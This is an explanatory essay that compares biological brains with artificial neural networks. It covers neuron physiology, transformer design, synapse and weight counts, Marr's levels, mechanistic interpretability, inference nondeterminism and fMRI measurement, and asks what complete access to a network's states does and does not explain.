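# Understanding brains and artificial neural networks: what full access reveals and what it leaves unexplained

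## Brains, artificial networks and what it means to explain them

A brain is an organ of nerve cells. An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a very large set of numbers, and a training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets those numbers. Both consist of many small units that affect one another through connections of differing strength, and in both it is hard to work out what the whole will do from what any one unit does. Neuroscientists have tried to explain brains for well over a century. The effort to explain large artificial networks in the same detail is only about a decade old, but its researchers can copy, read and change every number in the network they study, and neuroscientists have no such access to a brain. Researchers disagree about how much understanding this access brings, and the disagreement is partly about how the two kinds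 of system differ and partly about what "understanding" means.

### Two kinds of neuron

A biological neuron is a cell with a voltage across its outer membrane. At rest, the inside is about 70 thousandths of a volt below the outside, because the cell keeps pumping charged atoms across the membrane. Signals from other neurons push this voltage up or down. If it rises past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charge rushes in, and the voltage shoots up and falls back within about a millisecond. This pulse, called a spike, travels down the cell's output fibre, the axon, at nearly constant size, so the signal to downstream cells lies in whether and when the neuron fires.

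The axon meets other neurons at synapses, most of which are narrow gaps. A spike arriving there triggers the release of a chemical that crosses the gap and opens channels in the receiving cell. Some synapses raise the receiving cell's voltage and others lower it. A spike's effect varies because release is partly random and many synapses briefly weaken or strengthen after heavy use.

Other chemicals, such as dopamine and serotonin, act more slowly and over wider areas, changing how readily whole groups of neurons fire. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* that this lets one circuit do different jobs at different times without changing its wiring. Synapses also change over hours and years, depending on the activity of the cells on either side. Neuroscientists call this plasticity and regard it as a main basis of learning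 and memory.

The artificial neuron began as a drastic simplification of this cell. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts treated the neuron as a logic device that either turns on or does not, and argued that a network of such devices could calculate, a history that Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) retells. Modern units give graded outputs. Each one takes in some numbers (*x*), multiplies each by a weight (*w*), adds the products together with a constant called the bias (*b*), and passes the sum through a fixed function *f*:

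activation = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

One common choice of *f* returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. For example, suppose a unit has two inputs, with weights of 0.5 and −2, and a bias of 1. Inputs of 3 and 1 give 1.5 − 2 + 1 = 0.5, so the activation is 0.5. If the second input rises to 2, the sum drops to −1.5 and the activation is zero. The function has to be nonlinear, meaning that its graph bends, because otherwise any stack of units would reduce to a single weighted sum.

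That is all there is to an artificial neuron. It has no voltage, spikes or chemistry, and a single multiplication represents everything that happens at a synapse.

### From single units to a language model

Engineers arrange the units in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. Training starts from random weights. The training program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and calculates for every weight whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller. It then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process with more examples. For a language model, the basic task is to predict the next piece of text. Any ability the model has in grammar or arithmetic comes from its trained weights, since nobody programs in the rules. After training, the weights normally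 stay fixed, and only the activations change from one input to the next. Researchers still disagree about whether brains learn by anything like this procedure.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector. In A.X K2, a South Korean model with 688 billion weights, each vector has 7,168 numbers and passes through 61 layers, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). In each layer, a step called attention calculates how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and adds a mix of their information, weighted by relevance, to the current token's vector. Then a block of artificial neurons of the kind described above processes each token's vector separately and adds its own result. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for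 each of the 163,840 tokens in its vocabulary. The program picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the calculation again. To save computation, many of the largest models divide the block of neurons into "experts" and use only a few for each token. A.X K2 uses eight of 256 experts for each token, plus one that always runs.

### Comparing sizes

Textbooks and papers commonly say the human brain has 86 billion neurons. The figure comes from a 2009 study of only four male brains, and Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval for the average of about 73 to 99 billion. The only other whole-brain study Goriely could find used the same counting technique on five elderly women and gave an interval of 61 to 73 billion. Nobody has a clear explanation for the gap, so 86 billion is a reasonable round figure with a wide margin of error. According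 to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, about 16 billion of those neurons are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet, and the brain also has about 84 billion non-neuronal cells.

Estimates of the total number of synapses are rougher still, because they come from multiplication. *On human nanoscale synaptome*, which estimates the storage needed to record every synapse, multiplies the number of neurons by the average number of synapses per neuron, then halves the result because each synapse belongs to two cells. The halving is right only if the average counts a cell's incoming and outgoing synapses together. With 86 billion neurons, an average of 1,000 synapses per neuron gives a total of 43 trillion, and an average of 10,000 gives 430 trillion. The *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex*, a simulation, instead assumes a density of 660 million synapses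 per cubic millimetre, which gives about 330 trillion for a cortex of roughly half a litre. The total is probably in the hundreds of trillions.

An artificial network's weights can be counted exactly. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them, and about 104 billion are used in any one step, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Its predecessor, Kimi K3, is the same size, and Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) put the download at 1.56 terabytes. That is about four and a half bits per weight, and the whole file fits on an ordinary hard drive.

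The ratio of 330 trillion synapses in a brain to 2.8 trillion weights in an artificial network, about a hundred to one, means very little as a comparison of size, because synapses and weights work differently. A weight is a single number that has the same effect every time, while a synapse is a chemical connection whose effect varies with chance, recent use and the surrounding modulators. Training can change a weight from positive to negative, but a synapse that excites its target does not ordinarily become one that inhibits it. Two neurons can share several synapses, so the strength of one cell's influence on another may be spread over many contacts. A transformer also applies the same weights to every token in a text, whereas a synapse acts only between one particular pair of cells.

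Counting neurons instead does not fix the comparison, because how large the network looks depends on whether one counts its neurons or its weights. The dimensions of A.X K2 imply about 30 million artificial neurons, a few thousand times fewer than the number of neurons in a human brain, with an average of over 20,000 weights each.

### Specification, measurement and understanding

People arguing about whether artificial networks are easier to explain than brains tend to conflate three different achievements. A device as simple as a cash register is enough to show how they differ.

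Suppose an engineer has the cash register's complete circuit diagram and the rules by which each component responds to its inputs. This is a full specification, a record of parts, connections and update rules good enough to build a copy and run it. Suppose the engineer also measures the running system by attaching a probe to every wire and logging all the voltages during a day's sales. An engineer who had never come across arithmetic would still not know that the machine adds up prices. More circuit detail and more logs would not necessarily provide that understanding.

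In brain research, it is possible to have one of the three without the others. An electrode can measure the spikes of a cell whose inputs nobody has traced, which is measurement without a specification. A connectome, a map of neurons and their synapses, supplies part of a specification, but usually from dead tissue that has no activity left to measure. Anyone who holds an artificial network's weights and code has its full specification and can also log every activation. A customer who reaches a model only through a company's website has neither. Those who claim that complete access gives networks the advantage over brains start from these facts, but they still have to show how such access leads to understanding.

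Scientists do not agree on what counts as understanding a brain or an artificial network, but He and colleagues find some recurring themes in the debate among neuroscientists: predicting what a system will do, controlling it by changing its parts, and describing it in a form much simpler than the system itself. A full specification allows prediction, but only in the limited sense that anyone can rerun the network and see what comes out. It does not provide a simpler description, because a rerun of 2.8 trillion weights is as complicated as the network itself.

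An algorithm can also predict an outcome well from something that doesn't cause it. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on how neuroscience and machine learning have been swapping methods, gives the example of L-DOPA, a drug that relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine and can also cause headaches. An algorithm might use the headaches to predict symptom relief quite well. But a painkiller would stop the headaches without ending the relief, because the headaches never caused it. On this view, a causal explanation identifies the relations that still hold after someone interferes with the system, and finding them requires interfering as well as watching.

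Explanations of this sort usually describe a mechanism. Following the philosophers William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its component parts, their operations and their organisation. The organisation matters as much as the parts, since the register could not add if its components lay in a heap. A full specification of a system contains all its mechanisms, but it does not show where each begins and ends, or which of them produce the behaviour in question.

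### Marr's three levels

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, proposed that explaining an information-processing system means answering questions at three levels. He and his colleagues illustrate all three with a cash register.

The computational level concerns what problem the system solves, which for the register is addition. The algorithmic level concerns how the register represents numbers and what steps it takes to add them. It might hold them in decimal form, add the rightmost digits first and carry whenever a column reaches ten. Or it might use binary, where 89 plus 12 is 1011001 plus 0001100, giving 1100101, or 101 in decimal. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps, such as gears in an old mechanical till or transistors in a new one.

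The levels constrain one another only loosely. Gears and transistors can run the same algorithm, and two tills can print identical receipts even if one works in decimal and the other in binary. The output alone therefore does not show how a system works inside. Precise studies of small neural circuits have likewise found that widely different patterns of connection can perform the same function.

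He and colleagues use grammatical agreement in a language model to illustrate the three levels. A claim about the computation is that the model completes sentences correctly. A claim about the algorithm is that it finds the subject, works out whether it is singular or plural, and then chooses the verb to match. A claim about the implementation is that a given set of units encodes whether the subject is singular or plural. When they surveyed the field in 2024, most research on the insides of networks was at the implementation level, the lowest of the three.

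Researchers disagree about whether that is the wrong place to start. Marr held that someone who wants to understand how birds fly should begin with aerodynamics and study the material of feathers later. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki argues for the opposite order. He says that words such as "memory" come from everyday psychology and may not correspond to anything the brain does separately, so it is safer to document the hardware first and then ask what it could be for.

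The computational level can be hard to identify in artificial networks too, even though their builders choose the training objective. In one well-known case, engineers trained image networks to recognise objects, but tests with doctored pictures, such as a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, showed that the networks relied more on texture than on shape. The computation could be described as recognising objects, with texture as the method, or as recognising textures, and He and colleagues allow that either description can be justified. The levels are a way of sorting questions, and a network's specification does not determine which questions belong to which level. The line between algorithm and implementation may even be harder to draw in a network than in a brain, because the parts of a network are already arithmetic operations.

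### A shared vocabulary

The field that tries to supply the missing explanations is called mechanistic interpretability. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define it as the study of a network's inner computations to translate them into algorithms that people can understand. Chris Olah, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic and helped found the field, has compared the work to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program. But much of the vocabulary came from neuroscience. In 2020 Olah and colleagues asked what would emerge if researchers studied individual neurons and weights seriously and spent thousands of hours tracing their connections. The Transmitter's essay describes the programme as a sort of connectomics for artificial systems.

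Several neuroscience methods have counterparts in interpretability research. In the mid-twentieth century, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel presented stimuli, recorded which ones made a cell fire, and found cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges. Interpretability researchers did much the same with vision networks and found units that respond to curves. Neuroscientists also predict what an animal sees or does from its neural activity, which they call decoding. In artificial networks, the decoder is called a probe. Damaging or silencing a part to see what fails is called a lesion or inactivation in a brain and an ablation in a network. Both fields have also found it an obstacle that some neurons respond to several things at once. Neuroscientists say such a neuron has "mixed selectivity", and interpretability researchers call it "polysemantic". Interpretability researchers mostly treat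 this as a nuisance, while neuroscientists have been readier to see it as useful because it lets a population of cells represent more combinations.

Some of these methods were reinvented rather than borrowed. Researchers who studied language models had used probes for years before the mechanistic school adopted them, and according to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, some complained that the newcomers were rediscovering established methods. The Transmitter's essay similarly observes that machine-learning researchers often reinvent tools from neuroscience without knowing it. Researchers can use these tools more freely in artificial networks. They can record the activations a network produces on one sentence, insert some of them while it processes another, and see whether the output changes. The equivalent experiment is seldom possible in a living brain.

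## The argument from complete access to a network's states

The case for expecting artificial networks to be easier to explain than brains usually rests on access. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

1. Anyone who holds an artificial network's weights and code can record every number it computes on any input, change any of those numbers, and run it again.
2. Each number follows from earlier numbers by known arithmetic. Every output therefore has a complete trace, which leads back to the input and down to the bits and transistors of the computer.
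3. Nobody can do the same with a living brain. Instruments pick up a small part of its activity, and nobody can copy a brain or return it to an earlier state.
4. Someone who can trace everything a system does can explain what it does.

Conclusion: people can explain artificial networks, and they cannot explain brains.

Researchers seldom state the conclusion this bluntly, but the steps are familiar. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the contrast with brains in nearly these terms and adds that researchers can also inspect a model's training history. It also calls the field "pre-paradigmatic", the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's word for a science that has results but no agreed framework. The most detailed list of what access provides is in Chris Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), which explains why he finds his job so much easier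 than a neuroscientist's.

### Olah's list and Pope's aliens

Olah can record how every neuron in a network responds to millions of images. The recordings have no noise, the neurons do not tire, and he can go back to the same neurons to measure anything he missed. He also knows the weight of every connection, whereas a map of a brain's connections usually leaves out their strength. Because he knows the rule each neuron uses to compute its output too, he concludes that "in principle we have everything we need" to reason through the network.

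Experiments are also easy to run. Olah can silence a neuron, set it to any value or edit a single weight, and he cites a project in which researchers wrote a large part of a vision network by hand and inserted it into the trained one. He can also start from random noise and adjust an image until it strongly activates a chosen neuron, which helps distinguish a neuron that detects whole dog heads from one that detects only ears or fur. Because anyone can copy the file, researchers at different institutions can study the identical network. Olah's colleagues all know neuron 447 in one layer of a vision network called InceptionV1 as a car detector. Neuroscientists who study the same species still work with different neurons in each animal. Olah considers it a bonus that his experiments harm no animals, though he thinks people should ask whether artificial networks might at some point deserve moral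 consideration themselves.

One item on the list, the small number of distinct neurons, is out of date. In vision networks of this type, many neurons are copies of one another that look at different parts of the image. By Olah's count, the early layers of InceptionV1 have only about 1,000 distinct neurons, few enough for a small team to study every one. The first visual area of the human cortex has about 150 million neurons. Language models also reuse their neurons, at every token, but A.X K2 has some 30 million distinct ones. A researcher can still look at any of them, but there are too many for a team to inspect them all by eye.

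Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, reverses the comparison in a thought experiment. Aliens give researchers some AI systems, some about as clever as a rat and others as clever as a person. The researchers have a few decades to study them under the limits that neuroscientists face. Each AI is unique, its training data are gone, and the researchers can't pause, copy or rerun it. To see inside, they must open the hardware and insert at most ten electrodes, each so much bigger than the circuits that it records only the average activity around it. They have only the technology and statistical methods of the 1960s. Pope asks whether anyone would expect them to find the part of the hardware that carries the reward signal, to find it in much the same position in each AI, and to reward the AI by running a current through it.

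Neuroscientists did the equivalent in 1953, when James Olds and Peter Milner discovered that electrically stimulating certain regions of a rat's brain acts as a reward. To Pope, this suggests that brains may be easier to interpret than artificial networks of similar size, perhaps because their neurons are sparsely connected and their regions specialise. He accepts that there may be more ordinary explanations, such as the greater effort that has gone into neuroscience and the habit of publishing mainly successes. Locating a reward signal also does not explain how the brain computes it. Still, the thought experiment distinguishes how much of a system researchers can see from how easily its organisation can be explained, which the argument from access conflates.

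### One neuron, bit by bit

The claim that every output has a complete trace is easy to check on a single artificial neuron, such as one with inputs of 2 and 0.5, weights of 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 0.25. Its function *f* is ReLU, a common choice that turns negative sums into zero.

*f*(0.5 × 2 + (−1) × 0.5 + 0.25) = *f*(1 − 0.5 + 0.25) = *f*(0.75) = 0.75

The computer stores each of these numbers as a pattern of bits. Many networks use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, a form of scientific notation in base two. The first bit gives the sign, with 0 for plus. The next eight give the exponent, with 127 added so that the stored number is never negative. The last seven give the fraction that follows a leading 1, which the format omits because it is nearly always there. The output, 0.75, equals 1.5 × 2⁻¹. Its sign bit is 0, its stored exponent is −1 + 127 = 126, or 01111110 in binary, and its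 fraction is a half, or 1000000.

| Quantity | Value | Bits (sign, exponent, fraction) |
|---|---|---|
| First input | 2 | 0 10000000 0000000 |
| Second input | 0.5 | 0 01111110 0000000 |
| First weight | 0.5 | 0 01111110 0000000 |
| Second weight | −1 | 1 01111111 0000000 |
| Bias | 0.25 | 0 01111101 0000000 |
| First product | 1 | 0 01111111 0000000 |
| Second product | −0.5 | 1 01111110 0000000 |
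| Output | 0.75 | 0 01111110 1000000 |

Someone who asks why the output is 0.75 can trace the bits back to the inputs and check the answer by changing an input. If the second input rises to 2, the sum becomes −0.75. This differs from 0.75 only in its sign bit, which is now 1, so ReLU returns zero.

A language model does the same kind of arithmetic, but far more of it. Each weight requires roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a dense model with a trillion weights, which uses all of them for every token, needs about 2 trillion operations per token. A person who checked one operation a second without sleeping would take about 63,000 years. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses only about 104 billion of its weights for each token, so checking one token would take about 6,600 years. At two bytes per result, the dense model's trace would take up about four terabytes per token. A computer can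 store and search that much data, so length alone does not refute the argument, but someone still has to know what to search for.

### Rounding and repeatability

Researchers who want to experiment on a trace need to be able to produce it twice, which is surprisingly hard. Many services let the user set a model's "temperature" to zero, so that the program always picks the token with the highest score instead of drawing one at random. The same question should then get the same answer every time, but the answers often differ.

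The trouble starts with rounding. Bfloat16 keeps only eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which the computer has to round, and the usual rule takes it back to 256. Adding another 1 has the same result. If the computer adds the two 1s first, though, nothing gets lost:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 258

The order of addition therefore matters, unlike in ordinary arithmetic. Many chips keep the running total in 32 bits, which makes the errors much smaller but doesn't eliminate them. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, even a tiny error can change which one is picked. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In one run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another run on the same question, "have" was ahead by 46.65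 per cent to 46.64, so the program picked a different word and the rest of the answer continued from there.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models of seven or eight billion weights on 12 set-ups that differed in the type and number of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most networks) and in how many questions the program handled at once. On a mathematics competition, one model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the set-ups. The competition has only 30 problems, so this amounts to fewer than three answers. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by about one point. When the researchers switched to 32-bit arithmetic, the variation on the competition vanished for this model and nearly vanished in the other tests.

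*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in 2025 by Horace He and his colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, showed that in language models the order of additions changes mainly because the batch size changes. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up long sums differently for different batch sizes to keep all the GPU's cores busy. Programmers had often blamed parallel processing, on the theory that the cores finish in an unpredictable order and so the additions do too. But when the researchers multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU repeatedly, every result agreed to the last bit. An identical batch would also give an identical result, but the batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, and a user can't see their requests, let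 alone repeat them.

To measure the effect, the team gave Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion weights, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The team then rewrote the kernels to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the fix raised the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

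The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, adopted the method within the month, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Gond, Kamath and colleagues object in *LLM-42* that it slows down all of a server's work, including the part that does not need to be repeatable. The method also works only while the chip and the software stay the same, and as *DiFR* (2025) points out, real services run on a mixture of chips and software. In models that divide their neurons into experts, other people's requests can have a bigger effect than rounding, because each expert can take only a limited number of tokens and a crowded batch may change which experts process a given token. Deliberate randomness at higher temperatures is easier to deal with, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, because the operator can record the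 random-number generator's starting value and reuse it.

So the weights and the code do not quite fully specify a model in use. The update rules also include the order of the additions, and therefore the batch size, the chip and the software version. This weakens the claim that anyone with the weights can simply run the network again, but does not refute it, because a researcher can record all of these details and hold them constant on her own machine. The record of a single run is unaffected, since the computer can log the results whatever order the additions took. Nobody could list everything that would have to stay the same for a brain to repeat itself.

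### Why an explanation can ignore the transistors

An engineer could in principle trace the 0.75 down to the electric charges that store it, but an explanation of the network hardly ever needs this. A digital circuit treats any voltage within one range as a 1 and any voltage within another as a 0. Each stage restores the signal to a clean value, so small differences due to heat or manufacture do not accumulate. Unless something breaks, two chips with slightly different voltages will produce the same bits from the same instructions and numbers.

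Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, places the boundary between software and hardware at a chip's instruction set, the specification of all the operations the chip can carry out. A program is some sequence and combination of these operations, and the chip designer decides how the silicon performs each one. Machines can round differently because they carry out different arithmetic steps, or the same steps in a different order. An engineer can describe these differences without referring to voltages, so they are compatible with Kleiner's boundary.

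The argument is therefore wrong to stress that networks can be traced down to the hardware, because what helps researchers is being able to stop well above it. Engineers designed the digital boundary, so they know in advance that everything below it is irrelevant to what the network computes.

Nobody has found such a clean boundary in the brain. A spike is all-or-nothing, much like a digital 1, but its effect on the next cell varies and its exact timing can matter. Some of these details may make no difference to a given behaviour, but neuroscientists have to work out which ones case by case.

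In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, explains that digital computers use a lot of energy and precise manufacturing so that exactly the same model can run on different machines. The model is immortal because it outlives any one of them. Hinton calls the alternative "mortal computation". A computer that imitated biology could save energy by exploiting the quirks of its own parts, but what it learned would work only on those parts and would die with them. It could pass on its knowledge only by having a younger machine imitate its outputs, which Hinton says is slow and painful.

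This line separates digital from analog systems, so some artificial networks fall on the same side as brains. *Training End-to-End Analog Neural Networks with Equilibrium Propagation* (2020) proposes circuits in which the electrical components themselves are the network, with no layers of software in between. *Concepts and Paradigms for Neuromorphic Programming* (2023), on computers modelled on the brain, notes that hardware and software become hard to separate when a machine computes directly with its physics. A researcher studying such a network would have to measure it with instruments and could not copy it exactly, so much of Olah's list would no longer apply.

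### Brains are physical too

A sceptic can object that brains obey physical laws just as computers do, so a brain's activity also has a complete physical history, even if nobody can record it. On this view, "cannot be traced" means only that neuroscientists lack the instruments to record it.

The strength of this objection depends on what "cannot" means. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson counts a system as predictable if some technology allowed by the laws of physics could gather enough information about it, without destroying it, to give accurate probabilities for what it will do. Whether brains are predictable in this sense is an open question. Aaronson thinks the evidence is overwhelming that the brain's computation is classical at the scale neuroscientists care about, with no large-scale quantum effects. But he takes seriously the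 possibility that chaos, or limits on quantum measurement, would prevent anyone from copying a mind perfectly.

Kleiner's discussion of Hinton leaves a related uncertainty about what "mortal" means. It could mean that the brain runs an ordinary computation whose details outsiders happen not to know, in which case neuroscientists might one day find a level of description that captures the computation completely. Or it could mean that the brain uses physical properties that no ordinary program has, in which case there may be no such level.

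Nobody has shown that tracing a brain is impossible in principle, so the objection succeeds against that claim. It is much weaker against the practical claim. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, calculated that at the rate of progress then, it would take more than a century to record every neuron in a typical mammalian circuit for complex behaviour. Researchers choose experiments according to what they can do now, so this limit affects nearly everything they can find out.

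### A trace is not an explanation

The argument fails at the step from tracing to explaining, for the same reason that voltage logs did not explain the cash register. Nobody could tell from the toy neuron's trace what the neuron detects. A large model's trace lists trillions of operations without identifying the few that matter to a given question.

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) begins by contrasting a network's code with its weights. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and people understand those lines and teach them to students. Training then produces millions of weights. Anyone can inspect them all, but Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who felt able to explain how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

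Lillicrap and Kording think that complete access to a network's states still leaves us without a compact account of it. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for Go. Players have written books about the game for centuries, but however many rules someone learns, the ones left out still matter. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that any system with the range of human abilities is even harder to compress than a Go program, since people can play Go and do much else. They note that researchers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 numbers, and that the smaller versions were no easier to interpret.

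Lillicrap and Kording's reason is that the world is full of detail that does not follow from anything simpler. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. No short formula produces these facts, so a system must store them to use them. Some neuroscientists hope for a middle level of description like temperature in physics, which describes a gas without tracking its atoms. Lillicrap and Kording doubt it, because atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose traces of their past, whereas each neuron may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. They advise studying how brains and networks learn, since learning rules and architectures are short enough to write down.

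Gao and Ganguli had reached a similar point four years earlier by imagining that neuroscientists could measure every connection, every cell's activity and every change in a working circuit. They observed that researchers on artificial networks already had this access, yet a meaningful understanding "still eludes us". They borrowed a test from the physicist Richard Feynman, who held that people understand an equation when they can say something about its solutions without solving it. For a network, the test is whether someone can predict anything about its behaviour without running it. A trace of the network's states does not meet this test, because the only way to get one is to run the network.

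The same paper gives a reason to doubt that complete access is always necessary. When monkeys reach in one of eight directions, the activity of their motor cortex varies in only a few independent ways. Gao and Ganguli calculate that the number of neurons needed to recover this pattern grows only with the logarithm of the task's complexity, and recordings from the monkeys were consistent with this. A modest sample can therefore be enough to recover the overall pattern of activity in a simple task, but this does not reveal the wiring that produces it.

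There are two replies to this. One is that researchers can now say something about how a trained network reaches an answer. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that developers do not know, at a precise level, why a model chooses one word over another. But he also describes how researchers traced some individual answers through a few recognisable steps. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model first activated a representation of Texas and then one of Austin.

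The other reply is that an explanation of one behaviour can be short even if an explanation of the whole network cannot. Lillicrap and Kording's case is strongest against a short description of everything a network has learned. But a network might use a simple procedure to look up facts that are themselves impossible to compress, just as a library's catalogue rules are much shorter than its books. It is uncertain how far this reply goes, since Amodei expects a model to contain millions of such procedures, interacting in complicated ways.

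Lillicrap and Kording don't reject the comparison with brains either. Kording had earlier tried out neuroscience's methods on a microprocessor. They say there can be "no doubt" that a trained image network is easier to understand than a human brain, because researchers have all the information and can run any experiment. A few lines later they allow that brains might have features, such as strong modularity, that make them easier to understand. The second remark is more careful, because better access makes a network easier to study, but whether that makes it easier to understand also depends on how its parts are organised, as Pope argued.

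### Models behind a company's website

A more mundane objection is that most people lack this access, because the makers of many leading models keep the weights private. In the blog essay *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, Henry (2026) argues that calling such models "black boxes" confuses being unable to look inside them with not yet understanding what is there. Outsiders can't look inside because of a company's decision rather than anything about the technology, and the company's own staff can look whenever they like. Henry adds that not yet understanding a system is ordinary in a young science. Biologists still argue about how a worm with 302 neurons works, although they have had its wiring diagram since the 1980s.

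That answer is fair as far as the technology goes, but it changes little for outsiders, because only those who hold a model's weights have the advantage over neuroscience. Findings about an open model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro may not hold for a closed model with different weights. Outsiders also cannot check a company's explanation of its own closed model, and they would have trouble even reproducing the model's answers without knowing which chips it ran on and how requests were batched.

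### The version that survives

The argument holds up if it concludes that complete access helps researchers test explanations, not that it gives them explanations. Suppose a researcher with the weights believes that a certain group of neurons represents whether the subject of a sentence is singular. She can predict what will happen if she changes those neurons, then change them and check her prediction. If the result is ambiguous, she can try again on the same network in the same state, and a critic can repeat the experiment on a copy. A neuroscientist with an equally good hypothesis about a brain often can't run the experiment that would settle it.

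This version of the argument does not depend on brains being untraceable in principle, or on anyone following a bit into a transistor. It is also much weaker than the original. A researcher with complete access still has to work out which neurons to suspect, and a short explanation may not exist. The comparison between networks and brains is then an empirical question, to be settled by what researchers have managed to explain in each.

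## What brain scans can and cannot resolve

A researcher with an artificial network's weights can record a number for every neuron. Functional MRI (fMRI), the main way of imaging a healthy person's brain at work, usually gives one number for the blood in a block of tissue containing tens or hundreds of thousands of neurons. Other methods are faster or more detailed, but they also have gaps.

### From neural activity to a voxel value

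Neurons use oxygen, largely to restore the balance of charged atoms after signals have passed. When neurons in an area become more active, nearby blood vessels widen and bring in more blood. This usually supplies more oxygen than the cells take up, so the oxygen level of the blood in that area rises.

The scanner can detect this because haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, becomes magnetic when it gives up its oxygen. The scanner holds the head in a strong magnetic field, sends in radio pulses and picks up the signal that hydrogen atoms return. Oxygen-poor haemoglobin distorts the field around it and makes this signal fade sooner. When fresh blood washes some of that haemoglobin out, the signal lasts slightly longer and the reading goes up. Seiji Ogawa and his colleagues described the effect in rats in 1990, as *Advances in High-Field BOLD fMRI* (2011) recounts,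 and named it the blood-oxygen-level-dependent, or BOLD, signal.

A simple equation connects the quantities:

oxygen use = blood flow × fraction of oxygen extracted × oxygen content of arterial blood

Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, measured these quantities while people did mental arithmetic. In the areas where the BOLD signal rose, blood flow increased by 6.5 per cent and oxygen use by 3.1 per cent, so the fraction of oxygen extracted must have fallen by about 3 per cent (1.031 ÷ 1.065 ≈ 0.97). The BOLD signal rose by only 0.37 per cent.

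The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and produces a value for each one every second or so. A single value means little alone, so researchers compare a task with a control condition. Epp and colleagues alternated 30-second blocks of arithmetic with blocks in which people pressed a button to show whether a letter was a vowel. A program tests each voxel for a difference in signal between the conditions. The coloured patches in a published brain image are usually the voxels that passed this test. A scan involves tens of thousands of such tests, so some voxels will pass by chance. Researchers who did not correct for this once found apparent brain activity in a dead salmon.

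The comparison also depends on the choice of control. Logothetis (2008), in *What we can do and what we cannot do with fMRI*, points out that subtracting one condition from another assumes "pure insertion", meaning that a mental process can be added to a task without changing the rest of it. He thinks this assumption often fails for the task and nearly always fails for the neurons, because most brain processes are highly nonlinear.

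### How many neurons share one value

Stronger magnets give a stronger signal, which lets researchers use smaller voxels. Ordinary scanners have a field of 1.5 or 3 tesla. At 3 tesla, Epp and colleagues took a BOLD image every 1.2 seconds with voxels 3 mm across. *Differentiating BOLD and non-BOLD signals in fMRI time series* (2025) used a 7-tesla scanner at three settings. Images with smaller voxels took longer, with times of 0.93 seconds at 2 mm, 1.12 seconds at 1.5 mm, and 1.7 seconds at 1.1 mm.

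A few laboratories have used stronger magnets. *Functional MRI of the Human Hippocampus at 10.5T* (2026) reports 50-minute scans of four people with 0.5 mm voxels, a quarter of the volume of the smallest previously used for the hippocampus. *Bridging the gap with invasive imaging* (2026) reached 0.35 mm at the same field strength, also in four people. *Human fMRI at 11.7T* (Obriot, Amor and colleagues, 2026) assessed whether fMRI was feasible on an even stronger magnet, the Iseult scanner in France. Better hardware can also make scanning faster without a stronger magnet. In *Functional Imaging of Hippocampal Layers Using VASO and BOLD* (2026), a redesigned 7-tesla scanner took 3.26 seconds for each pair of images, compared with 5.66 seconds in an earlier study with similar voxels on a clinical 7-tesla machine.

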